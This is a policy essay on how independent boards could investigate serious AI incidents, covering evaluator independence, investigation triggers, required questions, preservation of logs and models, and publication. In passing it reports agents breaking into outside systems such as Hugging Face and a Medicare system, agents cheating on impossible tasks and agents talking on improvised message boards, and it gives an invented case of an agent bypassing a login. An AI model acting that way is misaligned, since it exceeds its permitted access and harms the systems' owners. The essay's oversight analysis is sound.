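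Anthropic's own criteria for independence cover money and operations but not friendships. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found similar gaps in AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still evaluating it.

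A ban on accepting such jobs for a year or two would deal with that case. Bak-Coleman also points out that the hope of being invited back is harder to remove. Disclosing that hope doesn't remove it. METR and Redwood's investigators admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls. The only real remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the next evaluator.

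The complaint about size is partly about money, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, some of it for investigating incidents. People are scarcer than money: Anthropic let in six METR employees, and three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, while the Columbia board had more than a hundred staff for one accident.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but if Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could tell the public and could not insist on staying.

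Nine days later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, made an argument in a personal capacity that can serve as a partial reply. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, Cotra argues, outside scientists can tell which of them are competent and "hard-hitting", and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that their judgement calls were right. This is a good defence of the Hugging Face report, which had a detailed appendix on methods but omitted the prompts given to the AI that read the transcripts, and a weaker one of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

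METR has found faults despite its closeness to the companies. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood, had also found several. METR may still have softened or left out findings elsewhere.

Gyges seems right that METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, and comparing METR to bank supervisors overstates its power. But the public may still learn something from its work, so METR is better described as a source of evidence about AI companies than as a check on them. A company that wants a real check needs to accept rules it can't withdraw from.

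### Starting an investigation

The developer should not be the only one who decides whether to investigate an incident. At OpenAI, employees choose which cases of misbehaviour to publish, and outsiders never see the ones they reject. A board could instead open an investigation when an incident meets a fixed criterion, such as an agent getting past an access control without permission, or when the owner of the system it entered complains.

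OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old runs. A developer might stop doing such searches if it expects every discovery to lead to an investigation. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by waiving fines for incidents that a developer finds and reports, while keeping them open to investigation, and by requiring some searches.

Investigating a random selection of incidents would take less work than investigating everything that meets the criterion. Suppose a developer records 200 incidents a year in the kind of log METR wants, and wrongly marks 20 of them as minor. If the board picks ten at random and examines them closely, it has about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of the 20. The developer can't know in advance which entries the board will pick. But it could still leave an incident out of the log, so the board would also need complaints from outsiders.

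Someone other than the developer should also appoint the investigators, because whoever appoints them usually writes their questions. BP's inquiries after Texas City and Macondo suggest that whoever commissions an inquiry influences the questions investigators address more than it distorts their answers.

The shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle. Few people can read agent transcripts well, and many of them work, have worked, or would like to work for developers. If a board hired 25 investigators and a serious case took ten of them six months, it could complete five such cases a year. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further, and a board that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might end up with investigators who could not understand the evidence.

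A board could begin with a small permanent staff and a list of approved outsiders. After an incident, it would choose a team from the list and pay for it from a levy on all large developers, so that the company under investigation would not be paying its own investigators. The company could object to an investigator for a stated reason, such as a job with a competitor, but could not propose a replacement. METR's staff could be on the list. They would still have friends at AI companies, but they would no longer need those companies' goodwill to get access.

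### Questions and evidence

Every investigation of a serious AI incident should cover a set of required questions that no one can remove. METR's list includes most of them. The main addition should be what people at the company knew beforehand and what they did about it, which neither METR's published questions nor its terms with OpenAI covered.

Investigators should also have to answer each question explicitly, even if the answer is that they don't know. In the earlier illustration, 30 of every 100 suppliers test their products deficiently. Suppose investigators get the evidence they need in 80% of cases and, when they have it, recognise 80% of the deficiencies. If they leave supplier testing out of a report whenever they find nothing, about 13% of the reports without a finding will concern deficient suppliers. Now suppose they must write either "we found no deficiency" or "we could not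 tell". Only about 8% of the suppliers given the first answer will be deficient, compared with 30% of those given the second.

A regulator can tell from these answers which suppliers to visit first, with no extra work by the investigators. The calculation assumes that missing evidence is unrelated to the supplier's testing. If careless suppliers also lose or hide their records, the true figure for "we could not tell" will be higher than 30%.

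Developers will object that questions about training touch their most valuable secrets. This is a reason to limit what investigators publish, but they should still ask the questions. A fixed list of questions can also waste effort, since the origins of a behaviour in training may hardly matter when a known software fault explains the incident. The simple solution is to let investigators, but not the developer, mark a question "not examined" and give the reason.

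Investigators should treat the dates in the terms of reference as a starting point. OpenAI's dates for the Hugging Face investigation left out May, when its agents were already using improvised message boards. Investigators should be able to follow evidence to an earlier month, another model or another company, as long as they record each extension of the scope.

An open-ended investigation may never finish, and a developer can't plan for a team that keeps asking for more data. Investigators could limit the extra work by sampling runs at random from outside the agreed dates. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, 300 runs chosen at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. AI systems could do most of the reading, with people checking the suspicious passages. If the investigators find no examples, the behaviour probably occurred in fewer than 1% of runs, assuming they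 would have recognised it. If they find several, they have good grounds for extending the investigation.

None of this is possible without the records, so the developer should have to keep the logs, the surrounding software and the model itself from the moment it learns of a serious incident. The duty has to start earlier for systems in which many agents exchange messages, because a developer can't preserve records that its software never made. Sidhu and colleagues warn that current agents' memory systems may not support tracing an incident afterwards.

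Security is the best argument against keeping the model. A model that has just broken into another company is dangerous to store and more dangerous to send elsewhere. Thieves also target outside investigators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a board that held copies of several developers' best models would attract much more capable ones.

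The copy can therefore stay with the developer, in isolation. On the day the duty begins, the developer would give the board a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. If anyone altered the files, their code would almost certainly change. Investigators could then visit, check that the code still matches, and run their tests on the developer's own isolated computers. This costs far less than a secure building for the board, and avoids the situation at OpenAI, where investigators could not query the main model.

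### Publication and follow-up

A board should publish the terms of reference at the start, before anyone knows the findings, so that readers can tell if a promised report never appears. The final report should list what the board or developer removed and whether each removal affected a conclusion.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo has some of this. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

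That condition may be tolerable for an assessment of a model, but it would be a poor rule for an incident investigation. An engineer's statement that a manager told the team to ignore an alert may be the only record of that instruction, and the company would have to confirm the accusation before anyone could publish it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest, and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. A better rule would let the company add its own account of the conversation but not suppress the engineer's.

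Describing each redaction carefully takes work, but most reports would need only a count of redacted passages by type (personal data, security flaws or training methods) and a mark beside any conclusion that depends on one of those passages.

The board should also have to meet a deadline and publish an interim report. Other developers may be running similar agents, and they can't wait a year to learn that impossible test tasks encourage cheating. The danger is that an early account will be wrong and people will remember it, as could easily have happened with OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

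An interim report should therefore contain facts that later evidence is unlikely to overturn, such as which model was involved, which systems it entered and what the developer has switched off. It should leave motives and root causes for later. Two or three pages within 30 days would be enough, and would take much less work than rushing the full analysis.

Finally, the board should publicly track what happens to its recommendations, as the NTSB does. Advice about a single model will often arrive after the company has replaced it, but monitoring, test environments and staff procedures usually last longer, so recommendations about them can still be carried out. Checking every promised repair would take more people than a small board has, so it could ask each recipient to publish a reply and then test only the most important repairs. Such a test might take about as much work as the exercise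 at OpenAI, in which two people found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring in three weeks.

### Evaluators, regulators and boards compared

The table compares evaluators invited on terms like those of 2026, a regulator that enforces safety law, and a standing AI board modelled on the NTSB.

| Rule | Invited evaluators | Regulator | Standing board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't control the trigger | No, they need an invitation | Yes, for events the law covers | Yes |
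| Someone else appoints the investigators | No, the developer chooses whom to admit | Yes | Yes |
| Core questions | Open to negotiation | Mainly whether the company broke a rule | Fixed by law or by the board |
| Evidence outside the agreed dates | Only with consent | If it bears on a possible breach | Yes |
| Logs and model kept | By agreement | By order | By order |
| Scope and redactions published | Often, but the company may redact | Often confidential | Yes, with some evidence protected |
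| Speed | Weeks or months | Varies widely | Often a year or more, with early facts |
| Recommendations followed up | Nobody has to reply | Can turn them into orders | Tracks replies in public |

The board does best on most of the rules, but it needs a law, money and several years to become good at its job. Invited evaluators can start almost immediately. They also have skills that a new public body would struggle to hire. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

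Of these bodies, only a regulator can force a company to make repairs. It is less suited to finding causes, because employees will be careful about what they tell someone who can fine their employer, and because its own rules may have contributed to the incident. The most promising combination is probably a board that selects and sends in people like METR's staff, and a regulator that acts on their published findings.

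Until such a board exists, developers could sign standing terms with an outside organisation before any incident takes place. A developer that signs a year before an attack has less reason to exclude any questions than one that negotiates the week after, when it already has some idea which ones will embarrass it. A developer could still break the agreement, but the public would be able to see that it had. Companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised to work with independent evaluators, and could publish such terms without waiting for a law.

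### Model terms of reference

An invented case illustrates the rules. On 3 March, an agent in a training run is assigned to compare prices for boiler parts. It gets past the login page of a plumbing wholesaler, copies a confidential price list and leaves a small file on the server. The wholesaler doesn't notice. The developer finds the transcript on 21 April, while searching old runs, and reports it. A standing board decides to investigate and publishes the following terms.

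| Clause | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1. The investigators will establish what happened and why, in order to prevent a repeat. They will not decide who is to blame. | A finding that an engineer's decision contributed is not a finding of fault. The absence of blame doesn't clear anyone. |
| 2. The board appoints and pays four investigators. None has worked for or advised the developer in the past two years, and none may take a job there for a year afterwards. | The developer did not choose the team. Friendships, or hopes of work at another AI company, may still have had some influence. |
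| 3. The investigators will answer six questions. (a) What did the agent do, and whom did it affect? (b) What instructions, tools and permissions did it have? (c) What safeguards and warnings existed, and what did staff do about them? (d) How did training contribute? (e) Has the same behaviour occurred elsewhere? (f) Will the planned repairs deal with the causes? For each, they will give an answer, or explain why they could not or did not examine it. | "No problem found" means that somebody looked. A reader can also see which questions remain for another body. |
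| 4. The investigation starts with the period from 3 March to 21 April. The investigators may go beyond these dates, and to other systems and organisations, and will record each extension. They will also examine 300 random runs from the three months before 3 March. | If the sample contains no similar break-in, such break-ins probably occurred in fewer than about 1% of runs in those months. |
| 5. The developer will preserve the model, software, settings and logs, and give the board a hash of the files today. The investigators may rerun the model and interview staff without managers present. | Nobody has altered the files since today without the board being able to detect it. Changes before today remain possible. |
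| 6. Interviews are confidential, except where someone is in serious danger. Records that already existed get no new protection. | Staff had some reason to speak openly, and the wholesaler can still seek the logs in court. |
| 7. The developer may ask the board to remove personal data, unfixed security flaws and technical secrets. The board decides, lists removals by type and marks any conclusion that depends on them. | A conclusion without a mark rests on evidence in the public report. A marked one depends partly on trust in the board. |
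| 8. The board will publish the basic facts within 30 days and a full report within nine months. | If the date passes without a report, one is missing. |
| 9. Recommendations may address anyone, including public authorities. Each recipient will reply in public within 90 days. | A reader can distinguish advice that someone rejected from advice that nobody answered. |

The sixth question would be the hardest to answer within nine months, because the developer may still be making the repairs. In that case, the investigators could answer that they had tested only one of the repairs. The wholesaler would care most about clause 3(a) and could have that answer within the first month.

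Four investigators working for nine months amounts to three years of skilled work, which is a lot for the theft of a price list. The board could reasonably begin by taking a month over questions (a), (b) and (e) and marking the other three "not examined". Another developer reading the short report would then know that nobody had yet looked at the training. If the sample of 300 runs turned up four more break-ins, the board would have a reason to continue.
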